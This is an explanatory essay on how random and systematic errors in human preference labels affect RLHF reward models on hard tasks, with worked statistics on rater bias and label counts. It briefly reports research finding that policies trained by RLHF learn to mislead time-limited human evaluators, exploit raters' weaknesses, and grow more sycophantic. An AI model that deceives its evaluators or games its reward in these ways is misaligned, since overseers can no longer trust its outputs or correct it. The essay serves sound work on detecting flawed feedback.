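# Random and systematic error in human preference labels on hard tasks

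## How human judgements become a reward, and two ways they can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. A person compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such picks to score any answer, and the AI system then trains to write answers that score highly.

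Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to use it on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot necessarily demonstrate it, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. Their raters compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds per choice on average. People who rate chatbots compare long summaries, programs and mathematical arguments, and they may not recognise which is better. A task is hard in this sense when the rater cannot reliably tell a correct answer from a wrong one with the time and tools given.

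Suppose the prompt asks for a proof of a theorem about whole numbers, and a rater has to choose between two answers. The first is correct but hesitant, with "I think" before every other step. The second is wrong because halfway through it divides by a quantity that may be zero, but it opens with "clearly" and sounds confident throughout. The rater studied history, has ten minutes, and can't check either proof.

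### From a choice to a trained policy

A preference label records that a rater judged one of two answers to the same prompt to be better. On some interfaces, raters also mark how strongly they prefer it, on a five- or eight-point scale. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers have often reduced that scale to a win or loss before training. The dataset then no longer distinguishes a rater's guess from a mathematician's confident judgement.

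Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the remaining steps for OpenAI's InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on those to get a starting model. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise labels, but these are far from independent, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled all the labels into one dataset. The reward model was itself a language model, altered to return a single number.

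In the last stage, the policy (the model that writes the answers) responded to a prompt, the reward model scored the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores. A penalty for moving away from the starting model kept this adjustment from going too far.

In that last stage, the reward model supplies the score in place of the raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three things that are easy to confuse: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. The person's weaknesses carry over into the score, and a policy in training can exploit them.

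Developers can skip human raters when a program can check the answer. Unit tests can score code, and a proof checker can score a formal proof. Lambert treats this as a separate part of training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. AI systems also supply a growing share of the feedback that once came from people. Part of the remaining human work has moved to hard problems at the limit of what models can do, where raters are presumably also most likely to lack the knowledge to judge the answers.

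### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn scores from picks, the reward model needs a rule that links the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the hesitant proof 1.5 and the confident proof 0.5. The difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that 73 raters in 100 pick the hesitant proof. It predicts an even split when the rewards are equal, and 95 in 100 when the difference is 3. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points between two players gives the odds of a win.

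Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. With many labels on one pair, the fitted difference in reward approaches the logarithm of the odds of raters choosing one answer over the other. If 70 of 100 raters chose the confident, broken proof, the difference is ln(70/30), or about 0.85, in its favour. Few real datasets have a hundred labels on a single pair, so the reward model has to generalise from each pair to similar ones.

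The formula already contains some randomness, since it predicts that raters split most evenly when two answers are close in reward. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one option is far better. Under that assumption, the formula never predicts that more than 95% of picks will favor one answer, however large the gap in reward.

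Both devices describe scattered mistakes, but neither has a term for raters who all lean the same wrong way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the model's assumptions that pairs are independent, with no effects of individual raters, and adds that real data often violate these assumptions. A shared lean goes into the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal case of unlimited labels and a reward model flexible enough to fit anything. In that case, if the formula can represent the raters' preferences, the fitted rewards reproduce them exactly, including any shared lean.

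### Random error and systematic error

Determining whether a rater erred requires a reference verdict, called the gold label. For questions about a long passage, Wen and colleagues used answers that three to five people had settled on without a time limit. For programs, they used a set of unit tests (34 on average). Gold labels can also be wrong, because a program with a rare bug may pass every test and several unhurried readers can share a misreading.

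Given a gold label, each pair has a per-item accuracy, which is the probability that a rater drawn from the pool labels that pair correctly. If the pool for the two proofs consists of graduate students, accuracy might be 0.9. A single label is then good evidence, and the Bradley-Terry model fits a reward for the correct proof that is ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than the reward for the broken one. At 0.5 the label is a coin flip and the fitted difference is zero. At 0.3 the label is misleading, because most raters pick the broken proof. Anyone who knew the accuracy was 0.3 could reverse every label and get an accuracy of 0.7, which would make these labels more useful than labels at 0.5, but usually nobody knows.

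A random error is a wrong label that is unrelated to any feature of the answers except how close they are in quality, as when a rater guesses or clicks the wrong button. A systematic error depends on some other feature of the answers, such as a confident tone, so it recurs in the same direction across raters or items. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes the same distinction for text labelling in general, between random errors, which make labels more variable without pushing them consistently one way, and systematic errors, which distort them predictably. Averaging over many labels removes random errors but not systematic ones.

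Guessing cannot take accuracy below 0.5. So when a pair sits at 0.3, something about it is drawing raters to the wrong answer. The reverse inference fails, because systematic error can also hide above one half. Imagine that a confident tone is worth 1 unit of reward to the average rater, whatever the subject. On an easy pair, where the correct answer's quality is obvious and worth 3 units, a confident wrong answer only narrows the lead to 2, and accuracy is still 0.88. On the two proofs the historian gets nothing from quality, because she cannot see it. The tone is all that remains, the difference is −1, and accuracy falls to 0.27. The bias is the same size in both cases. (Real tone effects need not be constant, and could well grow when raters have little else to go on.)

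### Random for whom, and with respect to what

Whether an error counts as random depends on who is in the pool of raters. Suppose one rater always distrusts hedging and another always distrusts an overconfident tone. Neither is random, since each would give the same answer tomorrow. But in a pool with equal numbers of both, accuracy on the two proofs is 0.5 and the mistakes cancel over many labels. If the pool is full of raters who distrust hedging, their mistakes become a bias. The same happens, less visibly, if a single such rater labels half the dataset.

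*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that splits labelling error into three parts: the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the rater, and noise that varies from one session to the next. Chew and colleagues fitted the model to 500 language-inference items, for each of which four raters decided whether one sentence follows from another. On the log-odds scale, error varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74), less between raters (0.30) and least between sessions (0.22). Raters therefore tended to make mistakes on the same items, which counts against treating their mistakes as independent. However, this analysis counted a label as wrong when it differed from the consensus, so a mistake that all four raters shared would have passed as correct.

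For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by the group left out, so most of what they learned held across contractors. Either shared good judgement or shared bias could have produced this result.

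Sometimes the way labels are collected creates errors that raters share. Shapira and colleagues point out that a rater may favour the answer that matches her own beliefs. This favouritism would partly cancel out across a large pool of raters with varied beliefs. But when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, any misconceptions in the prompt are also the rater's, so the labels should tilt towards agreement with the user. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and have not tested it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that labelling conditions shift raters' states in a correlated way, in which case even fatigue, a textbook source of random error, would bias the whole batch.

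Whether errors look random or systematic depends as much on the features considered as on the pool. Errors that follow tone will look random to someone who has never sorted the labels by tone.

### Error and taste

Raters can also disagree when nobody is wrong. Two mathematicians comparing two correct proofs, one terse and one with every step spelled out, may well prefer different ones. Chew and colleagues allow for this with a second version of their model, in which each rater has her own true answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that raters may be answering different questions, since "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another.

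We can't tell from the labels alone whether a 70–30 split means that the minority erred, the majority erred, or both sides followed their taste. We can't tell from agreement rates either, because two independent raters who are each right with probability 0.7 agree on 58% of pairs (0.49 plus 0.09), and so do two who are each right with probability 0.3. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 72% for its labelers. Raters choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so those labels were clearly more than noise, but some of the agreement could still have come from shared mistakes.

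Calling a label an error therefore requires knowing, from outside the labels, which answer is better. We know this for the two proofs because only one is valid. A rater who picks the confidently written but flawed proof produces the same label whether she saw the flaw and preferred the prose anyway, which is a matter of taste, or the prose convinced her that the proof was valid, which is an error.

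Many prompts have no fact that settles which response is better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its comparisons lacked an unambiguous ground truth, especially between similar outputs, so labelers often disagreed even when they understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent. A comparison of two wrong proofs is partly an exception, because both are known to be wrong. But if one contains a slip and the other is nonsense, the gold label depends on an expert's view of which is less bad.

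### When the rater cannot tell

Human accuracy on hard tasks can be close to chance. Wen and colleagues asked people which of two answers about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) was correct. The evaluators had three minutes and, to help them, a model's argument for one of the answers. They were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, even before the model had any RLHF training. When they had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, they were wrong 31% of the time.

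Such averages fit two different accounts of what people do when they have no real view, both of which Ghafouri and colleagues take from older behavioural research. In one, people answer because the question requires it, and the same person asked months later answers essentially at random. In the other, they form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. That research concerned opinions and consumer-style choices, so it applies to proofs only by analogy, but the historian could be choosing at random or going by the word "clearly".

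Random and systematic error can be hard to tell apart from accuracy over a whole dataset. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of proofs, each with one valid and one invalid proof. One proof in each pair sounds confident and the other hesitant, and the confident proof is valid in 50 pairs. Raters who guess will get about 50 pairs right, and raters who always choose the confident proof will get exactly 50 right. The difference shows only when the pairs are split by whether the confident proof is valid. Raters who guess get about half right in each group, while raters who choose by confidence get every pair right in one group and every pair wrong in the other. If labels on hard tasks are nearly coin flips, either the randomness or a pattern in the errors could be the main danger.

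## How many labels it takes to average errors away

When labels on a hard task are only slightly better than coin flips, a developer can try to compensate by collecting more. The number needed depends on the goal. Reliably judging one particular pair, such as the two proofs, can take hundreds or thousands of labels. Training a reward model that is right in general can take only one label per pair, provided there are enough pairs. Both estimates assume that errors are random, and they fail in different ways when the errors are systematic.

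### A majority vote on one pair

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the case of a single verdict in 1785, with juries in mind. Suppose an odd number n of raters label the same pair independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

$$M(n,p) = \sum_{i=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

If three independent raters are each right with probability p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With five raters, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if p is above one half, this probability rises with the number of raters n and approaches 1. This is because the share of correct labels approaches p as labels accumulate, and the majority is right whenever that share is above one half.

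The number of labels needed depends on how far p, the probability that a label is correct, exceeds 0.5. Among n independent labels, the share that are correct has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). For the majority to be right 95% of the time, p must be about 1.645 standard deviations above 0.5, which gives n ≈ 2.7 p(1−p)/(p−0.5)². Small values of n come from the exact binomial formula instead of this approximation.

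| Per-item accuracy | Labels needed for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 15 |
| 0.6 | about 65 |
| 0.55 | about 270 |
| 0.51 | about 6,800 |

Halving the margin by which labellers' accuracy exceeds 50% roughly quadruples the number of labels a majority vote needs to reach a given accuracy. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) cites an earlier study in which people comparing the behaviour of simulated agents made errors at rates of 12% to 37%. At those rates, a majority vote needs between three and about 40 labels per pair to be right 95% of the time, which a developer could perhaps afford on a small test set. If labellers were right only 51% of the time, no developer could afford enough labels.

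When each rater's probability of being right, p, is below one half, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. At p = 0.45, a majority of 270 raters is wrong 95% of the time. On the two proofs, a single rater who can judge only by tone is right 27% of the time, while a majority of three such raters is right 18% of the time and a majority of five 13%.

Condorcet's theorem assumes that raters are independent and equally accurate, with accuracy above one half. The assumption of equal accuracy doesn't matter much. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) reviews results showing that a large crowd still converges on the right answer if its average accuracy stays above one half by a fixed margin, and that a crowd with mixed accuracies does at least as well as a uniform one with the same average. For example, three raters at 0.7 produce a correct majority 78.4% of the time.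 Two perfect raters and one at 0.1 have the same average but always produce a correct majority, though this is because two of them are perfect, not because their accuracies vary.

A plain majority vote also counts experts and non-experts equally. Chhan and colleagues estimated each rater's reliability from the pattern of agreement among raters, then weighted the votes by reliability. With simulated raters, this usually beat a majority vote, especially when error rates varied widely among raters. The method still assumes that raters err independently and that most judge by the right standard.

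Recruiting more raters can also lower the average accuracy of the group. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, points out that if each new rater is less accurate than the last, and accuracy falls towards one half fast enough, the accuracy of the majority vote falls towards one half too. This could easily happen in a labelling project that starts with mathematicians, runs out of them, and recruits less accurate raters instead.

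A labeling budget can pay for more time per rater instead of more raters. Arrhenius and Markström compare one voter who gets all the available time with three who each get a third of it. They assume that a voter's accuracy rises linearly from 0.5 with time spent studying the question. If the full time brings one voter to 0.8, a third of it brings each of the three to 0.6, and their majority is right only 64.8% of the time. The three do better at every time budget only if they learn more than three times as fast as the lone voter, for instance because they can pool different knowledge. Linear learning is an optimistic assumption for hard tasks, since an extra hour may teach a historian no number theory. The result therefore supports giving more time to raters who can use it.

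### Average accuracy is not enough

Hard tasks most badly violate the assumption that raters are better than chance on every item. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it is hard for voters to be both independent and competent. Over a broad class of questions, people are probably right more often than not, but their errors are correlated because some questions mislead everyone. If we fix a particular question and all the evidence and distractions that the voters share, their votes may well be independent, but they are no longer better than chance if the question is misleading.

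In the encyclopedia's preferred theorem, items can be easy (accuracy above one half), misleading (below one half) or neutral (exactly one half). As the crowd grows, the share of items the majority gets right approaches the share of easy items plus half the share of neutral ones.

Suppose that of 100 pairs of proofs, raters have an accuracy of 0.8 on 60, 0.5 on 20 and 0.2 on the remaining 20. If the majority label decides each pair, one label per pair gives 62% correct verdicts, five labels give 68%, and 45 labels give 70%, which is the limit no matter how many labels are added. Someone who assumed that every pair had the average accuracy of 0.62 would wrongly expect 45 labels per pair to give 95%.

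Wen and colleagues' raters were wrong on 41% to 43% of questions about long passages, but this is an average across questions. If raters were right 58% of the time on every question, about 100 labels per question would be enough for a majority vote to be right on nearly all of them. If they were right 90% of the time on some questions and 30% on others, no number of labels would make the majority vote reliable on the questions with 30% accuracy.

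Raters on hard tasks rarely learn whether a label was correct, so they are unlikely to notice if they do worse than chance. This weakens an argument that Dietrich and Spiekermann mention, that worse-than-chance judgement should not last because voters who notice it can reverse their judgements.

### One label on each of many pairs

Most preference datasets aren't designed to give a reliable verdict on any single pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with public leaderboards that rank chatbots by votes. One such leaderboard had 130 chatbots and 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one, which is too little data to estimate a separate score for each answer. A reward model instead scores answers using features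 they share, so a label on one pair also provides information about thousands of others.

If 10,000 pairs of proofs each get one label, and each label has a 55% chance of being correct, about 5,500 labels will favour the better proof. Guessing would give about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. Suppose the proofs in each pair differ in that exactly one divides by a quantity that may be zero. If the reward model can represent the difference between sound and unsound division, the labels provide ten standard deviations of evidence about which is better. Making the majority label on each pair 95% likely to be correct would take 2.7 million labels.

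The standard way to describe random error in such a dataset is a uniform flip rate. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that a rater's true preference gets reversed with probability e, regardless of the content of the answers. If answer A would win with probability P without flips, it now wins when A was preferred and no flip occurred, or when B was preferred and a flip did:

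$$P_{\text{observed}} = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = (1-2e)P + e$$

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what has happened to A's lead:

$$P_{\text{observed}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A flip rate of e multiplies the lead by 1 − 2e, so the lead keeps its sign as long as e is below one half. Stronger preferences also stay stronger than weaker ones. Christiano and colleagues built a 10% chance of a random answer into their model, which is equivalent to a flip rate of 0.05 because half of random answers are right by chance.

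For many purposes, the reward only needs to rank answers in the right order. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that a reward that ranks all answers correctly leads to a policy better than the starting model, even if the sizes of the rewards are wrong. If training doesn't correct for flipped labels, they shrink the differences between rewards. A true difference of 1 looks like 0.78 at a flip rate of 0.1, and like 0.09 at 0.45.

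A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Sampling noise in a win rate falls with the square root of the number of labels and barely depends on the flip rate e when preferences are fairly close. Detecting a lead 1 − 2e times as large with the same confidence therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. The table assumes a pair where the better answer would win 73% of comparisons without flips.

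| Flip rate e | Observed win rate of the better answer | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 68% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 64% | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 59% | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 55% | 25 |
| 0.45 | 52% | 100 |

The number of labels needed to average out random error therefore rises slowly at first, then steeply as the flip rate approaches 0.5. A developer with a flip rate of 0.1 needs about 60% more labels than if they were clean. At 0.45, 100,000 labels are worth about 1,000 clean ones. Reducing the flip rate from 0.4 to 0.2 makes each label worth nine of the old ones. If giving raters three times as long achieved that, a third as many labels would still be worth three times the original dataset.

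Chowdhury and colleagues prove a matching result for policies trained directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. With n labels and d adjustable parameters, their policy falls short of the best possible expected reward by at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

so holding this bound fixed again means letting n grow as 1/(1−2e)². The result holds for a training loss that corrects for flips, and it requires a flip rate below one half that the developer knows (in practice the team tuned it on held-out data). It also assumes a simple form of policy, and a starting model whose answers cover the relevant features well. It is an upper bound, so real training may need fewer labels.

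### When flips depend on the answers

A uniform flip rate is implausible for hard tasks, since raters make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. This variation alone does little harm if the flip rate stays below one half on every pair, because the formula for A's lead still applies to each pair and the better answer remains the favourite. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) generalizes this to two-way classification, showing that a method that would eventually find the best classifier for such noisy labels also finds the best one for clean labels. But varying flip rates can change which pairs appear to have the stronger preferences. A 90% preference with a flip rate of 0.4 shows up as 58%, below a 70% preference with a flip rate of 0.1, which shows up as 66%. The 2016 paper proves that a broad class of noise preserves the order of preference strengths,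 but not all noise does.

If the noise is unrestricted, error rates can depend on both the item and its true label. Im and Grigas (2023) prove in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that more noisy labels then can't reduce the worst-case loss of accuracy below a floor proportional to the average noise rate. Getting below that floor requires some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

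Guarantees about preference data tend to exclude the dangerous case, in which labels are wrong more than half the time. Nishimori and colleagues let the error rate depend on which answer is better but assume both rates are below one half. Their motivating example is a rater who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's, whatever the quality. That rater is wrong every time GPT-3.5's answer is better, so the error rate in those cases is 1, which violates the assumption.

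Sun and colleagues explicitly assume that each rater has a bias towards or against each answer, and that the differences between these biases are independent random draws that average zero. They also assume that accuracy depends only on the gap in quality, rises with it, and never drops below one half. Under a version of this model, raters label 67.5% of pairs correctly at one setting and 77.8% when the quality of the answers is twice as spread out. Each label would then be about 2.5 times as informative, so choosing answers that differ more would help if the assumptions held. It wouldn't help with the two proofs, because the historian can't see the quality gap however wide it is, and the word "clearly" biases her and her colleagues in the same direction.

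### Raters who err together

Suppose now that raters' errors on a pair are correlated. If each label has variance v and any two labels have correlation r, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{v}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

Independent labels would give v/n. So n correlated labels are as precise as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. Survey statisticians have used this correction since the 1960s, for samples in which people come in clusters. At r = 0.2, ten raters are worth 3.6 independent raters, 100 are worth 4.8 and 1,000 are worth 4.98. The ceiling is 1/r, or 5. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits for estimates with jointly normal errors and described the ceilings as remarkably low.

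Raters' votes can be correlated even when the raters never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared surroundings (such as noise or heat) as common causes of this correlation. All the raters of the two proofs read the same word "clearly", and they may also have had the same training and the same ten minutes to judge the proofs.

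In the earlier example of 100 pairs with accuracies of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, raters' correctness is correlated across the pairs even if they label each pair independently. If one rater got a pair right, the pair is more likely to be easy, so the next rater is more likely to get it right too. This correlation equals the variance of accuracy between pairs divided by p(1−p) at the average accuracy, or 0.0576/0.2356, which is 0.24. The ceiling is therefore about four independent raters. About four such raters with an accuracy of 0.62 would be right about 70% of the time, which is the limit we found by counting misleading pairs.

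There is little data on how strongly human raters' errors correlate on hard preference tasks. Chew and colleagues measured variation between items that roughly converts to a correlation (r) of about 0.1, which implies a ceiling of about ten raters. The true correlation could be higher, because their figure leaves out mistakes that all raters shared.

Copies of a single AI model are an extreme case. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to 30 copies of a small language model answer difficult multiple-choice questions from college subjects. Even before discussion, agreement between copies corresponded to a correlation of about 0.97. After discussion, the number of distinct answers had a ceiling of about 1.2, so 30 copies offered little more variety than one. In their tests, only mixing models from different families raised this ceiling.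 These figures measure agreement on answers, not on errors, but a developer who replaces 30 human raters with 30 runs of one model should still not count them as 30 independent opinions.

The effective number measures how precisely the labels estimate the average vote, but it is a less reliable guide to whether the majority is right. In a model with an opinion leader, for example, each rater copies the leader with probability f and otherwise judges independently with accuracy p. When the leader is wrong, the share of correct votes in a large crowd is (1−f)p, so the majority is still right only if f is below 1 − 1/(2p). Dietrich and Spiekermann give this as the condition for a large crowd to be infallible.

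When p = 0.6, for example, the threshold is one sixth. If raters follow the leader 10% of the time, 64% of a large crowd chooses the right answer when the leader is right and 54% when the leader is wrong, so the majority is correct either way. If they follow the leader 25% of the time, only 45% choose the right answer when the leader is wrong. The majority is then wrong whenever the leader is, which is 40% of the time if the leader is no more accurate than anyone else. With such a leader, the correlation between raters is f², so it rises only from 0.01 to about 0.06. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates opinion-leader models into correlations more generally, so results proved for one kind of model can carry over to the other.

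On hard tasks, even a little such influence can make the majority wrong, because the threshold approaches zero as p approaches one half. A model's argument can play the role of the leader. Wen and colleagues' evaluators read a model's argument for one of the answers, and everyone judging a question could have relied on the same argument. If raters would be right 58% of the time on their own, the majority of a large group goes wrong once more than about 14% of them adopt the verdict of a wrong argument.

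When training a reward model, spreading the labels over more pairs avoids the correlation between labels on the same pair. Ten labels on each of 100 pairs, at r = 0.2, are worth only about 360 independent labels, whereas one label on each of 1,000 pairs avoids this loss. This only works if the shared mistakes are specific to each pair. If raters are swayed by a confident tone, they make the same mistake on many pairs, so labels on different pairs also share an error.

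### More labels from a biased pool

Suppose raters can partly tell which proof is correct, and correctness adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing a proof, while a confident tone adds 0.8. When the hesitant proof is correct and the confident one is wrong, the confident proof leads by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives its win rate as 1/(1 + e^−0.3), or 57.4%. Raters who considered only correctness would choose the wrong proof 37.8% of the time.

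With 100 independent labels on this pair, the 95% interval around the expected result is about 10 percentage points either way, from 48% to 67%. It includes 50%, so the labels don't settle which proof raters prefer. With 10,000 labels, the interval is 1 point either way, from 56.4% to 58.4%. It is then practically certain that raters prefer the confident proof, but anyone who takes that preference to show which proof is valid will be just as certain that the wrong proof is valid. The estimated reward gap in favour of the wrong proof is 0.3 give or take 0.4 with 100 labels, and 0.3 give or take 0.04 with 10,000.

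The bias here is nearly 20 points (57.4 minus 37.8), while the standard deviation of the win rate is about 49 points divided by the square root of the number of labels. With seven or more labels, the bias is larger than the standard deviation, and most of the error cannot be reduced by adding labels from the same pool.

Adding random flips would make the bias harder to notice but wouldn't remove it. At a flip rate of 0.3, the confident proof wins 53% of comparisons instead of 57.4%. A developer who looked at a few hundred labels might see only noise and order more labels.

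Now suppose that the dataset contains many such pairs, and that the confident proof is the correct one in half of them. In that half, tone and correctness favor the same proof, the lead is 1.3, and raters choose correctly 78.6% of the time. In the other half they choose correctly 42.6% of the time, so average accuracy is 61%. The majority vote of five raters per pair is right 65% of the time, but the majority vote of 101 is right only 53% of the time. As more raters are added, accuracy approaches 50%, because large majorities get every pair in the first half right and every pair in the other half wrong.

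Someone who knew only that 61% of the labels were correct might assume a uniform flip rate of 0.39 and plan to collect 22 times as many labels as clean data would require. If those labels covered new pairs, a reward model trained on them would learn the 0.8 for tone about as precisely as the 0.5 for correctness.

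## Testing whether the errors in a set of labels are random or systematic

If 61% of the labels in a dataset are correct, the raters may be making scattered mistakes, or they may share a lean towards confident answers. A developer can often find out which from a few hundred pairs, in five steps:

1. Obtain a gold label for each pair in the sample.
2. Collect several independent preference labels on each pair.
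3. Plot how per-item accuracy varies across the pairs.
4. Compare error rates in opposite directions, for example when the correct answer is the more confident one and when it is the less confident one.
5. Check whether raters err on the same pairs more often than independent errors would.

The test starts with gold labels because preference labels alone cannot reveal a mistake that most raters share. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) likewise argues that when software extracts numbers from scientific papers and the same misreading becomes the majority value, no purely statistical method can tell it from the truth.

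The extra labels should come from the same pool of raters as the dataset, under the same time limit, or the test will measure a different pool. Raters shouldn't see each other's choices, and the order of the two answers should be random. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) suggests three to five raters per item and stresses that raters' assignments must overlap. If one group of raters labels only pairs that nobody else sees, its low accuracy could be due to either hard pairs or poor raters.

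### Two pools that are both right 55% of the time

Suppose raters in pool A have an accuracy of 0.55 on every pair. Raters in pool B have an accuracy of 0.9 on half of the pairs and 0.2 on the other half. In both pools, 55% of single labels are correct. If five raters label each pair, the pools look very different:

| Correct labels out of five | Share of pairs in pool A | Share of pairs in pool B |
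|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 16.4% |
| 1 | 11.3% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 27.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 | 33.7% | 6.2% |
| 4 | 20.6% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 29.5% |

Most pairs in pool A have two or three correct labels out of five, while most pairs in pool B have either very few or almost all correct. The majority of the five raters is right on 59% of pairs in pool A and 52% in pool B. As the number of raters grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% in pool A but 50% in pool B, because half of the pairs in pool B are misleading.

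With few labels per pair, chance alone can make error rates vary widely between pairs. If everyone guesses on a pair, there is a 3% chance that all five of its labels will be wrong, so about six in 200 such pairs will look badly misleading when they are only hard. With ten labels per pair, that chance falls to about one in 1,000.

Agreement between raters gives a more compact measure of the same spread. Two independent raters agree on a pair with accuracy p with probability p² + (1−p)². Averaging this over all pairs gives

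$$\text{agreement} = \bar{p}^2 + (1-\bar{p})^2 + 2V$$

where p̄ is the average accuracy and V is the variance of accuracy between pairs. In pool A the variance is zero and two raters agree 50.5% of the time. In pool B every pair lies 0.35 above or below the average, V is 0.1225, and they agree 75% of the time. A developer who knows the average accuracy from gold labels can therefore estimate the spread with only two labels per pair, and 100 pairs would be plenty to tell these two pools apart.

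Milder systematic error is harder to detect. Suppose accuracy is 0.65 on half of the pairs and 0.45 on the rest. The average is again 0.55, and the majority vote still ends up at 50%, but agreement is only 52.5%, two points above pool A's. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a developer would need about 4,900 pairs with two labels each, or roughly 120 pairs with ten labels each. Ten labels on a pair allow 45 comparisons between raters instead of one, so they provide far more information about shared errors. For training a reward model, by contrast, it is usually better to spread labels over many pairs.

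### What agreement statistics miss

Without gold labels, 75% agreement could mislead, because a pool with an accuracy of 0.85 on every pair would also produce it. In that pool, a majority of five would be right 97% of the time, compared with 52% here.

Correcting agreement for chance doesn't show whether errors are random or systematic. Kappa statistics subtract the agreement that raters would reach by chance and rescale the rest so that perfect agreement is 1. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.01 in pool A and 0.5 in pool B. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.4 count as moderate agreement. A developer who chose between the pools by kappa would keep pool B, whose errors voting can't remove, and reject pool A, whose errors would average out.

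*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that agreement measures are not designed to detect systematic errors. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels with the help of AI judges, assigns probabilities to two explanations of any agreement, that the label is correct and that the judges share a bias, and updates them as new judgements arrive.

Multiple-choice questions make shared errors easier to see than pairwise comparisons do, because there is more than one wrong answer to choose. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 AI models and found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The same check would work on human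 raters. A pairwise comparison has only one wrong option, so raters who err always choose the same one. If they are comparing proofs, asking them which step of the rejected proof is faulty would show whether they also erred for the same reason.

### Errors in one direction

The plot of per-item accuracy can show that some pairs mislead raters, but not why. Comparing error rates by direction tests a guess about the reason. Suppose that in pool B the correct answer is the confident one in the half with accuracy 0.9 and the hesitant one in the half with accuracy 0.2. Sorting the pairs by tone then gives error rates of 10% and 80%. Sorting them by an unrelated property, such as which answer appeared on the left, gives 45% in both groups. When raters accept or reject single answers, the two rates to compare are the share of wrong answers they accept and the share of correct answers they reject.

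This comparison needs only one label per pair, so a developer can run it on an existing dataset once gold labels are available. It will usually detect a difference of about 20 percentage points with 100 pairs on each side, and about 6 points with 1,000 on each side. Several labels on the same pair should not count as separate observations here, because anything unusual about the pair can affect all of them.

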